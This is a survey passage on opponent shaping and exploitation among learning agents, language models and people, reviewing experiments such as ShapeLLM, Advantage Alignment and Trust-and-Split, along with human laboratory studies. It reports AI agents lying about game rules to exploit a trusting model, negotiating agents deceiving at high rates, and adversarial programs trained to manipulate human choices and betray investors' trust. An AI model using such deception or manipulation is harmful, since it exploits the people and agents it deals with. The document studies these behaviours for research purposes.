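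The best exploiters did badly against each other. M-FOS and SHAPER earned 1.42 and 1.35 when they met, not much more than the 1 point for mutual defection. They did even worse in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve they get 3 each, and if both go straight they crash and get nothing. M-FOS averaged 3.91 against a naive learner, which had learned to swerve, but when M-FOS played SHAPER they averaged only 0.06 and 0.26 respectively.

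Lee and colleagues suggest that M-FOS and SHAPER behave like this because they trained only against naive learners. When M-FOS instead trained increasingly against another M-FOS agent, the two cooperated almost all the time in the prisoner's dilemma. A shaping agent's training partners therefore strongly affect whether it exploits or cooperates, and a developer who knows only an agent's algorithm can't predict how it will treat customers.

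Lee and colleagues also entered their own method, DUOS, in which a trained network uses the record of each match to update the agent's policy. Once trained, the network has no access to the other agent's policy or rewards. Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS cooperated in 16% of rounds by the end, while the naive learner cooperated in 93%. Against a copy of itself, DUOS cooperated in 93% of rounds overall.

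They then replayed each series against the naive learner, with DUOS using its final policy from the first match. The naive learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds. Its earlier cooperation had come from the way DUOS's policy changed over the 50 matches, so testing only the final policy would not have shown that DUOS could exploit anyone in this way.

DUOS had the best average score across the tournament's five games, but it came first only in the prisoner's dilemma. It came fifth of seven in Stag Hunt, a game about coordinating on the better of two outcomes. In the Coin Game, it learned like an ordinary reinforcement learner and showed no shaping. Average scores also depend on which other algorithms take part. DUOS came first in Chicken until SHAPER joined, then dropped to third.

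The tournament doesn't settle how good the rival methods are, because Lee and colleagues had trouble reproducing some of them. SHAPER fell slightly short of their standard in the prisoner's dilemma, but they included it anyway. COALA-PG has no public code, and their reconstruction passed one of two checks. They left out Advantage Alignment because none of their six training runs reproduced its published result in the prisoner's dilemma. Neither the code nor the payoffs for that experiment were public, so the reconstruction may be at fault rather than the method.

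## Simulation experiments with agents that learn from each other

Most of the policies in the previous section consisted of a few numbers, such as five probabilities of cooperating. A language model has billions of weights, has tendencies learned from human text, and can also adapt within a game through in-context learning. Researchers have begun to test whether language model agents can also exploit each other's learning, and whether they can learn to cooperate.

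### A language model as the shaping agent

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* introduces ShapeLLM, which adapts SHAPER to language models. SHAPER stores its memory in a recurrent network, which standard language models lack, so ShapeLLM puts the memory in the prompt. Before each move, the shaping agent and the naive learner both read the result of the last round. The shaping agent also reads a tally of all earlier results, including those from previous games.

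Both agents were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model with about two billion weights. Each chose its move by writing a single symbol, such as C or D. A game lasted 20 rounds. The naive learner updated its weights with PPO after each game, while the shaping agent updated only after every five games and tried to maximize its total reward over all five. After training, each pair played 100 more games. The table gives the average payoffs per round. Its last column gives the lowest average payoff that an opponent could force on a learner with a no-regret guarantee in a long game.

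| Game | Two naive learners | Shaping agent | Its opponent | Lowest no-regret average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 4 and a lone cooperator 0. The shaping agent therefore came close to the highest possible score. It cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply, held steady for a while so that the learner kept cooperating, and finally cut back slowly until it almost always defected. With these payoffs, no extortion strategy of the kind Press and Dyson described can average more than 3.67, because such strategies never push the opponent's average below 1.

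In Stag Hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing, and one who hunts hare gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 1 otherwise. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the other player does so more than half the time. Nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hare, so they averaged 1.30. With a shaping agent, every pair settled on stag.

The researchers checked whether the shaping agent won only because it had more information. They gave one of two naive learners a count of the results in the current game, and both still earned 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma. They also trained new shaping agents against learners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, and these agents averaged at least 3.95 in each case.

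These results come from pairs of agents that had trained together, so they don't show how a shaping agent would do against a learner it hadn't trained with. The researchers also adjusted the shaping agent's training settings for each game and opponent, because the standard settings gave very different results from run to run. Such adjustments may not be possible when dealing with an unfamiliar learner.

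### What a payoff of 0.10 says about the learner

In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting always scores exactly 1 point more than cooperating in the same round (4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). A learner's regret for not always defecting therefore equals the number of rounds in which it cooperated. The shaping agent could score 3.96 per round only if the learner cooperated in about 99% of rounds, which amounts to a regret of nearly 2,000 points over the 2,000 rounds of the final games.

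A no-regret learner might have earned 0.10 for a short time while it was still learning, but it couldn't have stayed there. Constant defection earns at least 1 in every round, whatever the other side does, so a no-regret learner's average must approach 1 or more. For example, if its algorithm limits regret to 100 points over 10,000 rounds, it averages at least 0.99.

The learner would have done better by always defecting, however the shaping agent reacted, because a constant defector gets at least 1 per round even after punishment. Avoiding later punishment therefore can't justify the learner's cooperation, a possibility that regret alone leaves open because it takes the other player's moves as given. The same result is easier to see in matching pennies, where the learner lost almost every round but could have averaged zero against any opponent by choosing at random.

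The learner used PPO, which has no such guarantee, and was penalised for moving far from the original model's behaviour. Neither fact fully explains the result, because two learners with the same settings learned to defect against each other. A likely cause is that PPO learns only from the moves the learner makes. Each update used 100 rounds, so a learner that cooperated 99% of the time would have defected about once per update, giving it very little evidence that defection earned a higher reward. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

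The prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies results therefore depend on a weak learner. The Chicken and Stag Hunt results are compatible with a no-regret guarantee, because the best reply to a driver who always goes straight is to swerve, and the best reply to a stag hunter is to hunt stag. In these two games, the shaping agent had to move the learner to an outcome that the learner had no reason to leave, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it had to keep the learner from leaving.

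In the prisoner's dilemma, however, every act of cooperation adds a point of regret, so a no-regret learner must stop cooperating with everybody, even a partner who plays tit-for-tat. In another experiment, the shaping agent received 6 points for mutual cooperation instead of 3. It then led the learner to cooperate, and the two averaged 5.88 and 2.86 points respectively. A no-regret learner would have defected here too, and could have ended up with about 1. Tit-for-tat cooperates with those who cooperate, and in this game its total never falls more than one point below what constant defection guarantees.

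### Ordinary training makes language models greedy

Piche and colleagues tested what happens when language models learn from each other by ordinary reinforcement learning. They used models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, mostly with seven or eight billion weights. Each model played against itself and learned with a version of GRPO, a method that makes the moves in a game more likely if that game went better than others with the same random draws.

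The experiments used three games of ten rounds each. The first was the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Its prompt didn't name the game and called the moves A and B, so that the models couldn't simply repeat text about it from their training data. In the second, two players divided hats, books and balls whose values they both knew.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, includes conversation. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The players split ten coins, each worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends the other one message, and then both say at the same time how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their requests. Both then see the hands and requests before the next round, so each can tell whether the other lied.

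If both agents are honest and let the winner take all ten coins, the winner gets 100 points and the other gets nothing, so each averages 50 points if they win equally often. If both ask for all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to the winner and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5.

Every model family ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models cooperated some of the time at first but gradually stopped. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but then asked for all the coins. The models were naive learners, and nobody had trained them to be hostile.

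Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 with Advantage Alignment, the method that rewards concessions after good rounds and retaliation after bad ones. For comparison, they trained "defectors" with ordinary reinforcement learning, and "cooperators" to maximize the sum of both players' rewards. The table shows the average scores per round in Trust-and-Split.

| First player and second player | First player's score | Second player's score |
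|---|---|---|
| Defector and defector | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator and cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator and defector | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and defector | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The cooperators scored even lower against defectors than cooperating required. A player who asks for all ten coins with a winning hand and none with a losing hand would average 25 points against a defector. The cooperators got 17.5, so they must often have asked for fewer than ten coins even with a winning hand.

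Advantage Alignment agents lost only a little to defectors. They also took advantage of cooperators, scoring 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1. But cooperators still did better against them than defectors did, who scored 30.0, so a self-interested partner has a reason to cooperate.

Training was unreliable. In each of the two dividing games, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and one run was unstable in the prisoner's dilemma. If the two failed runs in Trust-and-Split each earned 27.5 against themselves, the other six must have averaged about 46, so the average of 41.6 in the table is not typical of either group. Piche and colleagues also tried the method on Olmo 3, a model from another family, with Qwen's settings unchanged. All three runs broke down and produced malformed text, though better settings might have worked.

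Without the Advantage Alignment term, all runs became greedy in every game, even though the agents still practised against a pool of their past versions. With the term but without the pool, the agents fell back to greedy play when dividing hats, books and balls. An untrained model told to play tit-for-tat did something close to it in the prisoner's dilemma, but didn't cooperate robustly in the other two games.

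### Training a best response to a frozen model

To find a model's weaknesses, a researcher can freeze its weights and train an opponent to earn as much as possible against it, instead of testing it against a few opponents written in advance. The model then follows a fixed rule, as tit-for-tat does, so the opponent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. The model can still adapt in context during a game, but it starts each new game with no memory of the previous ones.

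Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, with seven billion weights, to play Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights. The smaller model did badly at first, but after roughly 50 training steps (about 3,200 games, at 64 per step) it began to exploit the larger one, and the gap in scores kept growing. The result is an average over three runs.

Part of the learner's method was to misstate the rules. When it had scissors and the target had rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that the target should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted these claims. In an example that Piche and colleagues examined, it reasoned about the arithmetic of the split but not about whether its opponent might be lying.

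The learners trained only against themselves were honest about their hands. Learners lied when they had a target that believed them, so an agent's honesty with copies of itself is weak evidence of how it will treat a more trusting partner.

The same procedure worked against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial OpenAI model that the researchers could reach only through its public interface. Exploitation began after about 150 steps. They ran this experiment once, which took about 56 hours on one graphics processor and cost $300 in fees. An attacker can therefore exploit a model without access to its weights, if they are allowed to play thousands of games against it and can measure the results.

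When the target was instead a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the learner failed to exploit it and learned to cooperate, on average over eight runs. This is good evidence that the agent's reciprocity works against more than the defectors it was tested with, but it doesn't prove that no exploit exists. A trained opponent's gains are only a lower bound on how exploitable a model is, and a stronger opponent or longer training might achieve larger gains.

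The comparison between the two targets is also uneven. The Advantage Alignment agents had trained extensively on Trust-and-Split, while GPT-OSS-120B had only its prompt. Both OpenAI models were set to use little reasoning, and Piche and colleagues didn't report results with more. The experiment shows that a much larger model can lose to a small one that has practised against it, but not how often this would happen in games the larger model had been prepared for.

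### How mutual extortion can turn into cooperation

Advantage Alignment uses a learning rule that takes the other agent's rewards into account. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got agents to cooperate without such a rule by changing which co-players the agents trained against.

The agents were small recurrent networks playing a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, both players scored 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 2 and the cooperator −1. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a simple program with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it had.

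Weis and colleagues used a standard actor-critic method and a second learning method called predictive policy improvement. The second method trains a network to predict the coming moves and rewards, simulates 15 rounds ahead for each possible action, and shifts towards the action with the better predicted result. Both methods led to cooperation. To find out why, Weis and colleagues broke the process into four steps.

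They first trained an agent only against the random programs. A fixed habit does badly against such varied opponents, so the agent learned to work out during a game what kind of opponent it had and switch to a best response. Its behaviour changed during the game as a learner's would, although its weights stayed the same.

Next, they froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, averaging about 0.9 points per round with predictive policy improvement and 1.25 with the actor-critic method. The actor-critic agent earned more than a cooperator can earn from another cooperator, but its irregular play suggests that it had found a more complicated strategy than ordinary extortion.

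In the third step, two extortioners trained against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within the game, and weight updates then reinforced the change until both cooperated.

A simpler calculation shows how this can happen. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two copies of the extortion strategy from the theory section end up defecting forever and get 1 each. If one of them starts cooperating 10% of the time after mutual defection, its own average rises to 1.23 and the other's rises to 1.70. If the other player then makes the same change, both average about 1.73. Each extortioner rewards the other's cooperation, so both have a selfish reason to become more cooperative.

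The fourth step combines the earlier ones in the mixed group. The random programs force every agent to keep adapting within games. This leaves each learner open to extortion by the others, and their pressure on each other leads to cooperation.

Two changes to the training made the agents defect instead. In one, Weis and colleagues removed the random programs, so each agent met only another learner. In the other, they kept the programs but identified each opponent to the agent, either by giving it the program's five probabilities or by marking the opponent as a learner. The agent then didn't need to infer this from its opponent's behaviour. It could also treat games with other learners as a separate problem, and the first change had shown that agents trained only on those games defect.

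The results with predictive policy improvement came from ten runs. The actor-critic version was less stable in the third step, where the agents in some of its five runs started to cooperate and later returned to defection. So mutual extortion pushes agents towards cooperation, but it doesn't guarantee that they will keep cooperating.

The account develops an earlier one by Meulemans and colleagues, in which naive learners updated their weights between games and other agents learned to shape that learning. The shaping agents extorted the naive learners, but became cooperative when they later trained against each other. However, a group of only shaping agents with no practice at extortion kept defecting. Adding naive learners to the group let the shaping agents see how their behaviour affected what others learned, and they learned to cooperate even if they had started by always defecting.

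The same account explains a weakness in LOLA. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few learning steps ahead, but did badly against each other when they looked many steps ahead. Over many steps, the naive learner that each agent imagines diverges from its actual opponent. Each agent then learns to extort that imagined learner, and its calculation leaves out the other agent's resistance.

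Besides games defined by payoff tables, Meulemans and colleagues tested CleanUp-lite, a two-player game about a shared resource. Players earn points by picking apples, which grow more slowly as a nearby river becomes polluted. Cleaning the river takes time away from picking, so each player would prefer the other to do it. A player can also freeze the other for a few steps. Shaping agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning, but the naive learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods. When two shaping agents trained in a mixed group, they shared the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less often than agents trained by the other methods.

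### When adapting helps and when it hurts

The learner in ShapeLLM and the frozen agent in Weis and colleagues' second step lost for much the same reason. Both changed their behaviour in response to rewards that the other side had practised controlling. The ShapeLLM learner adapted by updating its weights over many games, while the frozen agent adapted within a single game. Switching off training after deployment therefore doesn't remove the weakness from a model that still learns in context.

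Adaptation also made cooperation possible, because an agent that never responded to its partner would give the partner no reason to cooperate. Two such agents would each be better off defecting. When only one agent could shape the other's behavior, it took most of the gains, but when both could and they kept training against each other, they often ended up cooperating.

The further training is essential. In the tournament by Lee and colleagues, M-FOS and SHAPER had learned to exploit naive learners, and when they played each other they earned little more than they would have from mutual defection. Mutual extortion is therefore a poor safeguard when two companies' agents meet for the first time and both are already good at exploiting learners. The conflict may be long and costly before either agent changes, and it would last longer if a company updated its agent only every few months.

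Varied training partners don't always produce cooperation either. The language models that Piche and colleagues trained without the Advantage Alignment term also played against varied opponents, drawn from a pool of their past versions, and still became greedy. This may be because the past versions were mostly becoming greedy too, whereas some of the random programs in Weis and colleagues' experiment rewarded cooperation. It may also be because the language models played only ten rounds, which left little time to work out an opponent's strategy and benefit from knowing it. No experiment has directly compared the two explanations.

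Reciprocity protected agents better than either learning quickly or not learning. A frozen Advantage Alignment agent couldn't be led step by step into a worse policy, because its weights no longer changed, and it still punished greed within the game. GPT-OSS-120B was also frozen but didn't retaliate effectively, so freezing helps only if the agent's policy is already good.

### Many customers instead of one opponent

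All three main experiments involved two players at a time. In ShapeLLM, the naive learner trained only on rounds against the shaping agent. A shop agent that learns from 1,000 equally active customers gets only 0.1% of its data from each, so a single customer would have far less influence over what it learns. A group of customers who shared a tactic could have much more influence, but none of these experiments shows how large the group would need to be, or whether its members would keep to a plan that requires losses at first.

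The games also gave players information they often lack in real dealings. Both sides knew the payoffs in the matrix games, and Trust-and-Split revealed every lie at the end of the round. A shop, by contrast, may never find out whether a customer's parcel was really damaged. Reciprocity is harder when an agent can't tell whether it has been cheated, since it will sometimes punish honest customers and reward dishonest ones.

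### Larger models and free conversation

ShapeLLM's researchers suggested that larger models might be better at shaping others or harder to shape. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that size alone helps. It tested language models in a game between a seeker and a hider, against several programmed opponents. Against the most advanced opponent, which modelled how another agent learns, the 3-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider. The 72-billion-weight version did worse, scoring −13.0 and −16.1. Asking models to reason more didn't consistently improve their results either. Some comparisons mixed results from different software set-ups, so they don't isolate the effect of size or reasoning. The models were also playing against a program and weren't trying to change what it learned.

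Practice seems to matter more than model size in bargaining, as it did in Trust-and-Split. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to negotiate purchases in free conversation with a seller played by another language model. When the seller was told to be insulting and threatening, the trained buyer secured more than three times as much of the available gain as the strongest reasoning models without this training. But the seller didn't learn, so the study doesn't show whether the buyer's advantage would last against sellers that adapt to it.

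Free conversation also gives agents more ways to mislead. *Evolving Deception* (2026) studied language models that bid against each other for contracts. The agents had a deception rate above 84% even without permission to deceive and before they had evolved through repeated interaction. Explicit permission made GPT-5 agents put more deception into their bids but didn't help them win.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) comes closest to combining larger models, conversation and learning on both sides. In its experiments, buyers and sellers haggled over everyday goods such as rice and soap for up to six rounds, with a message and a price offer in each. The buyer always valued the item more than the seller did, so a deal could always benefit both. In some trials, only one side knew the other's limit.

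The first experiments tested five models without further training, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. With all five, the better-informed side got less of the gains, although theory predicts that it will get more. For example, when only the seller knew both sides' limits, buyers played by Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 70% of the gains and sellers 29%. The uninformed side made ambitious offers, and the informed side gave way to them even though it tried to mislead. A language model acting as judge rated the informed side's honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 meant withholding information without lying.

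Miceli-Barone and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train agents for profit. The agents became stronger bargainers and less honest. When buyer and seller trained together, the sellers became aggressive and took the larger share, and total gains fell below those of untrained agents. The total gain in this game depends only on whether the two sides reach a deal, not on the price, so the jointly trained agents must have reached deals less often than the untrained agents, which did so at least 97.5% of the time. Each negotiation was separate, so unlike the agents in Trust-and-Split, these agents couldn't reward or punish each other in later negotiations.

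## Laboratory experiments with people and adaptive programs

The programs that exploited language models had first practised against them over thousands of games, but people in a laboratory play an unfamiliar program for an hour or less and have to work out how it reacts as they go. Experimenters have tested whether people can exploit a program that learns and whether a program can steer people.

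### A market game against five learning rules

Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, had people play a Cournot duopoly, a standard model of two firms selling the same product. In each round both firms choose how much to produce, and every extra unit from either firm lowers the price by 1. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, firm 1's profit is

(108 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁

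as long as the price stays above zero. In the Nash equilibrium both firms produce 36 and earn 1,296. A firm can do better by always producing 54. The other firm's best response is then 27, and the two earn 1,458 and 729. The first firm is then called the Stackelberg leader.

In all, 681 people played 40 rounds each, 50 of them in a laboratory in Bonn and the rest over the internet. They knew that the other firm was a program with a fixed algorithm, but not which of five learning rules it used. The table gives average outputs for internet players who could see all earlier rounds.

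| Rule | How the program chose its output | People's average output | Program's average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | Most profitable reply to the person's last output | 52.0 | 27.8 |
| Fictitious play | Most profitable reply to the person's whole record | 46.1 | 31.9 |
| Trial and error | Moved 4 units up or down, continued if profit rose, turned back if it fell | 49.0 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Chose at random, favouring outputs close to those that had earned it most | 47.5 | 35.7 |
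| Imitation | Copied whichever firm had earned more in the last round | 46.4 | 48.4 |

In a pilot study, players had guessed the predictable rules too easily, so Dürsch and colleagues added some randomness to them.

Against every rule except imitation, people produced much more than 36, the program cut its output, and people earned more than the program. Dürsch and colleagues count this as exploitation, but people didn't always earn more than the equilibrium profit of 1,296. First-time players averaged slightly less than that against best response, fictitious play and trial and error, and considerably less against reinforcement learning. On average, people beat the equilibrium profit only when they played again, and only against best response and fictitious play. Most repeat players were internet users who had chosen to come back, so their better results may partly reflect who returned.

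### Strategic teaching

Strategic teaching means giving up some profit now to change what the other side learns and so earn more later. Opponent-shaping programs also do this, but here people had to discover it themselves.

Suppose both firms are producing 36 and the person switches to 54. A best-response program still produces 36 in that round, so the person's profit falls from 1,296 to 972. In the next round the program cuts its output to 27, and the person earns 1,458 per round from then on, recovering the loss in two rounds.

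Fictitious play is slower to teach because it also counts the earlier rounds. If the person has produced 36 ten times, they must produce 54 for about 20 more rounds before the program's output falls to 30. The person earns more than in equilibrium only when the program's output is below that level. In the experiment, people gained an advantage over best response almost immediately, but over fictitious play only gradually.

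One player found a better plan than steady leadership. Against best response, this player kept repeating four outputs, with slight variations. Leaving out the program's random noise, the cycle works like this:

| Person's output | Program's output | Person's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

When the player floods the market, the program stops producing in the next round, and the player profits for three rounds while the program recovers. The player's comments on the game were "tried to trick him" and "tricked him". The player averages 1,520 per round, which is more than a Stackelberg leader earns and close to the 1,522 from the best possible cycle. The player can earn more than the Stackelberg value because a program that always replies to the last move has no regret guarantee.

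Few people taught the program so skilfully. Against best response, 19% of first-time players produced at least 50 units in at least 36 of the 40 rounds, as a determined leader would, and 32% did so in repeat games. To look for broader evidence of teaching, Dürsch and colleagues simulated a player who could predict the program's next output exactly but ignored how its own choices would affect the program later. Repeat players earned more than this simulated player against best response, trial and error, and reinforcement learning. Since they couldn't have predicted the programs any better than the simulated player did, they must have gained by influencing them or by luck.

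Luck mattered most against reinforcement learning. That program gave every output a starting score of 78 and then added the profits it earned, so early results strongly affected its later choices. After a profit of 1,000 in the first round, it had a 47% chance of choosing an output within five units of its first one in the second round. Nine of the ten best players faced this program. The winner averaged 2,117 per round because the program had settled at about 10 units and the winner produced roughly the best reply to that.

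### Why imitation resisted

Both firms sell at the same price, so whenever that price is above cost, the larger producer earns more. An imitator therefore copies an increase in output instead of reducing its own. If both firms produce 36 units and the person then raises output to 54, the person earns 972 and the program 648. The program then raises its output to 54 too, and both earn nothing.

The person can't undo this by producing less. The best reply to 54 is 27, which earns the person 729 and the program 1,458, so the program keeps producing 54. Producing more than 54 doesn't help either, because both firms then lose money and the person loses more. Random noise aside, the person's own choices have trained the program to act as a Stackelberg leader.

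People would have earned more by accommodating the imitator. A person who always produced 34 against an imitator that started at 40 would earn 1,156 per round. People actually earned less than half as much against imitation as against best response, fictitious play or trial and error. Some seem to have noticed the problem, since 16% of those who played again opened with low outputs, compared with 1% of first-time players. But a program that starts at 40 earns more than a person who produces 27, so its rule would not lead it to copy the lower output.

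The imitation program was hard to exploit but not profitable. Its profits and its opponents' profits both fell during the game. The fictitious-play program was exploited but still earned over 1,000 per round, the most of the five programs. An owner who cares about income and doesn't mind losing to customers would choose fictitious play.

Programs have had mixed success in exploiting people. Dürsch and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which learning programs played simple two-action games against people. The programs responded when people departed from equilibrium, but too weakly to gain much.

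### Whether people treat programs differently

When people played a similar market game against each other, they produced about 9% less than the equilibrium output. Against the programs, they produced 33% more than equilibrium, or 17% more in the laboratory. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had slightly different prices and numbers of rounds. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because people care about being fair to another person, or because they expect a person to be harder to fool and more likely to retaliate.

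*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments that help to separate these explanations. Participants dealt with either a person or an AI agent in four classic social dilemmas and a new game about reciprocity. They expected the AI agent to be as cooperative as a person but cooperated less with it, though only when this served their own interests. They reported feeling guilty about exploiting people but not AI agents. Distrust can't explain this behaviour, since participants trusted both kinds of partner equally, and a lack of concern for the program is a better explanation.

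These findings are about how willing people are to exploit a program, not how quickly they learn to do it. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* finds that people in some cultures exploit cooperative machines no more than they exploit cooperative people. A company therefore can't assume that customers in different countries will treat its agent the same way.

### People facing extortionate programs

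Press and Dyson's theory predicts that a player who adapts to earn more will end up cooperating fully with an extortioner. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested this prediction on 60 students. Each played 60 rounds against one of four programs without being told whether the opponent was a person.

Two of the programs were extortionate, and the stronger of them enforced a surplus three times its opponent's. The other two were generous, which means they also tied the two players' payoffs together but let the opponent earn at least as much as the program. Against all four programs, a person earned most by always cooperating.

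| People's cooperation rate | Against extortionate programs | Against generous programs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole game | 34.2% | 67.7% |
| First ten rounds | 30.3% | 53.0% |
| Last ten rounds | 39.7% | 76.0% |

The extortionate programs won every individual contest but earned less overall than the generous ones. The strong extortioner averaged 19 euro cents per round and its opponents about 13. The strongly generous program averaged 24 cents and its opponents about 28. If people had cooperated throughout, the strong extortioner would have earned about 37 cents and its opponents about 19.

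People who resisted extortion gave up money. Against the strong extortioner, a person who cooperated ten percentage points less often lost 1.1 cents per round, and the program lost 2.9 cents. By the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extortioner refused to cooperate at all, compared with one of the 30 people facing a generous program.

Hilbe and colleagues consider whether people had too little time to learn that cooperating would earn them more. They doubt it, because people learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated. More than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. Habit is another possible cause. People cooperated in 81% of rounds after the other side had cooperated and in 22% after it had defected. Because an extortioner defects often, someone playing roughly tit-for-tat would punish it even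 without noticing the unequal shares.

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* tested the effects of length of play and of knowing that the opponent was a computer. Eight equal groups, totalling 256 students, played against either the strong extortioner or the strongly generous program, for either 60 or 500 rounds, with or without that knowledge. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0.

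When people didn't know, the generous program earned more than the extortionate one in the 60-round games, and its lead was even larger over 500 rounds. More time by itself therefore didn't make people accept extortion. When people knew, the two programs earned about the same over 60 rounds, but over 500 rounds the extortionate program earned 2.94 points per round and the generous one 2.26. Cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. In the final 60 rounds that program averaged 3.13 points per round, more than mutual cooperation yields.

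In this case the program's influence grew as people adapted, because people who learned to earn more also raised the program's earnings. They still earned much less than people facing the generous program, who earned about 2.75. Under the three-to-one rule, an extortioner's average of 2.94 leaves its opponents with about 1.65.

People may care less about fairness when they know they are dealing with a machine, whether they are exploiting it or it is exploiting them. Karpus and colleagues' participants felt little guilt about exploiting an AI agent, and the students in the 500-round games seem to have felt little need to punish a computer for exploiting them. The two studies used different games and participants, so this link is tentative. If it holds, customers who are told that a company's agent is an AI could take more advantage of a lenient agent and put up with more from a harsh one.

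Refusing to cooperate could still be worthwhile if the extortioner might change its behaviour, as a person can. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* offers little support for this. Its participants played each other for 49 rounds, with a €10 bonus in some groups to reward competitive play. The partners of extortionate players often defected in response, but the extortionate players didn't become more cooperative towards the end. Excluding the bonus, they earned less than generous players in a group that was offered no bonus. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people try to extort each other, but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down.

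### Training a program to steer people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained programs to find their own ways of influencing people, whereas an extortioner follows a formula worked out in advance. They first recorded people doing a task and trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to steer this network. The adversary could train for hundreds of thousands of steps this way without taking up anyone's time. Finally, they tested it on new participants.

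In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and a smiling or sad face showed whether they had earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary selected which squares would give a reward. Its goal was to get people to choose one square, the target, as often as possible, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time.

The adversary mostly achieved this through timing. It rewarded the target at the start until the person preferred it, and only occasionally after that. It assigned the other square's rewards to moments when the person was unlikely to choose that square, so most went unseen. If the person began choosing the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Some people tended to return to the target after trying the other square without reward, so the adversary placed a reward on the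 other square just after they had left it.

These tactics depended on knowing how people learn. An adversary trained against Q-learning steered Q-learners to the target 73% of the time, but the network that imitated people only 58% of the time. The adversary trained for people steered Q-learners to the target only 55% of the time. Real people were a little harder to steer than the network that imitated them, which chose the target 76% of the time.

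A second task shows that an adversary may need only limited control to make people err more often. People had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the 350 symbols and had no access to people's responses. People made 11.7 errors on average with the adversary's order, compared with 9.5 with a random order. The adversary had put more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes.

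The third task was a trust game of ten rounds. In each round, a person playing the investor received 20 units and could send some to the adversary, which played the trustee. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximize its own income returned a lot in the early rounds to build trust, then cut its repayments sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that chose its repayments at random. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary to make the two sides' total earnings as equal as possible, which reduced the gap. For example, if the investor sent 10 units, it returned about a third of the resulting 30, leaving both with about 20.

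People were adapting when the effects on choices and trust appeared, but the tasks were short. The income-maximizing trustee also relied on surprising people. Someone it had already betrayed would probably invest less in a second game. The network was trained only on data from people who hadn't met the adversary, and Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge that its predictions may fail when an adversary pushes people into unfamiliar situations. They suggest retraining the network on the new data and repeating the process, which they expect will often converge. But if the same people keep taking part, each new adversary will face people who have learned from the previous one.

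### People and language models

Every program described so far in this section was built for one game. Language models can play many games and talk, so people may respond to them differently. Much of the research has compared models with people or tested models on scripted imitations of human play.

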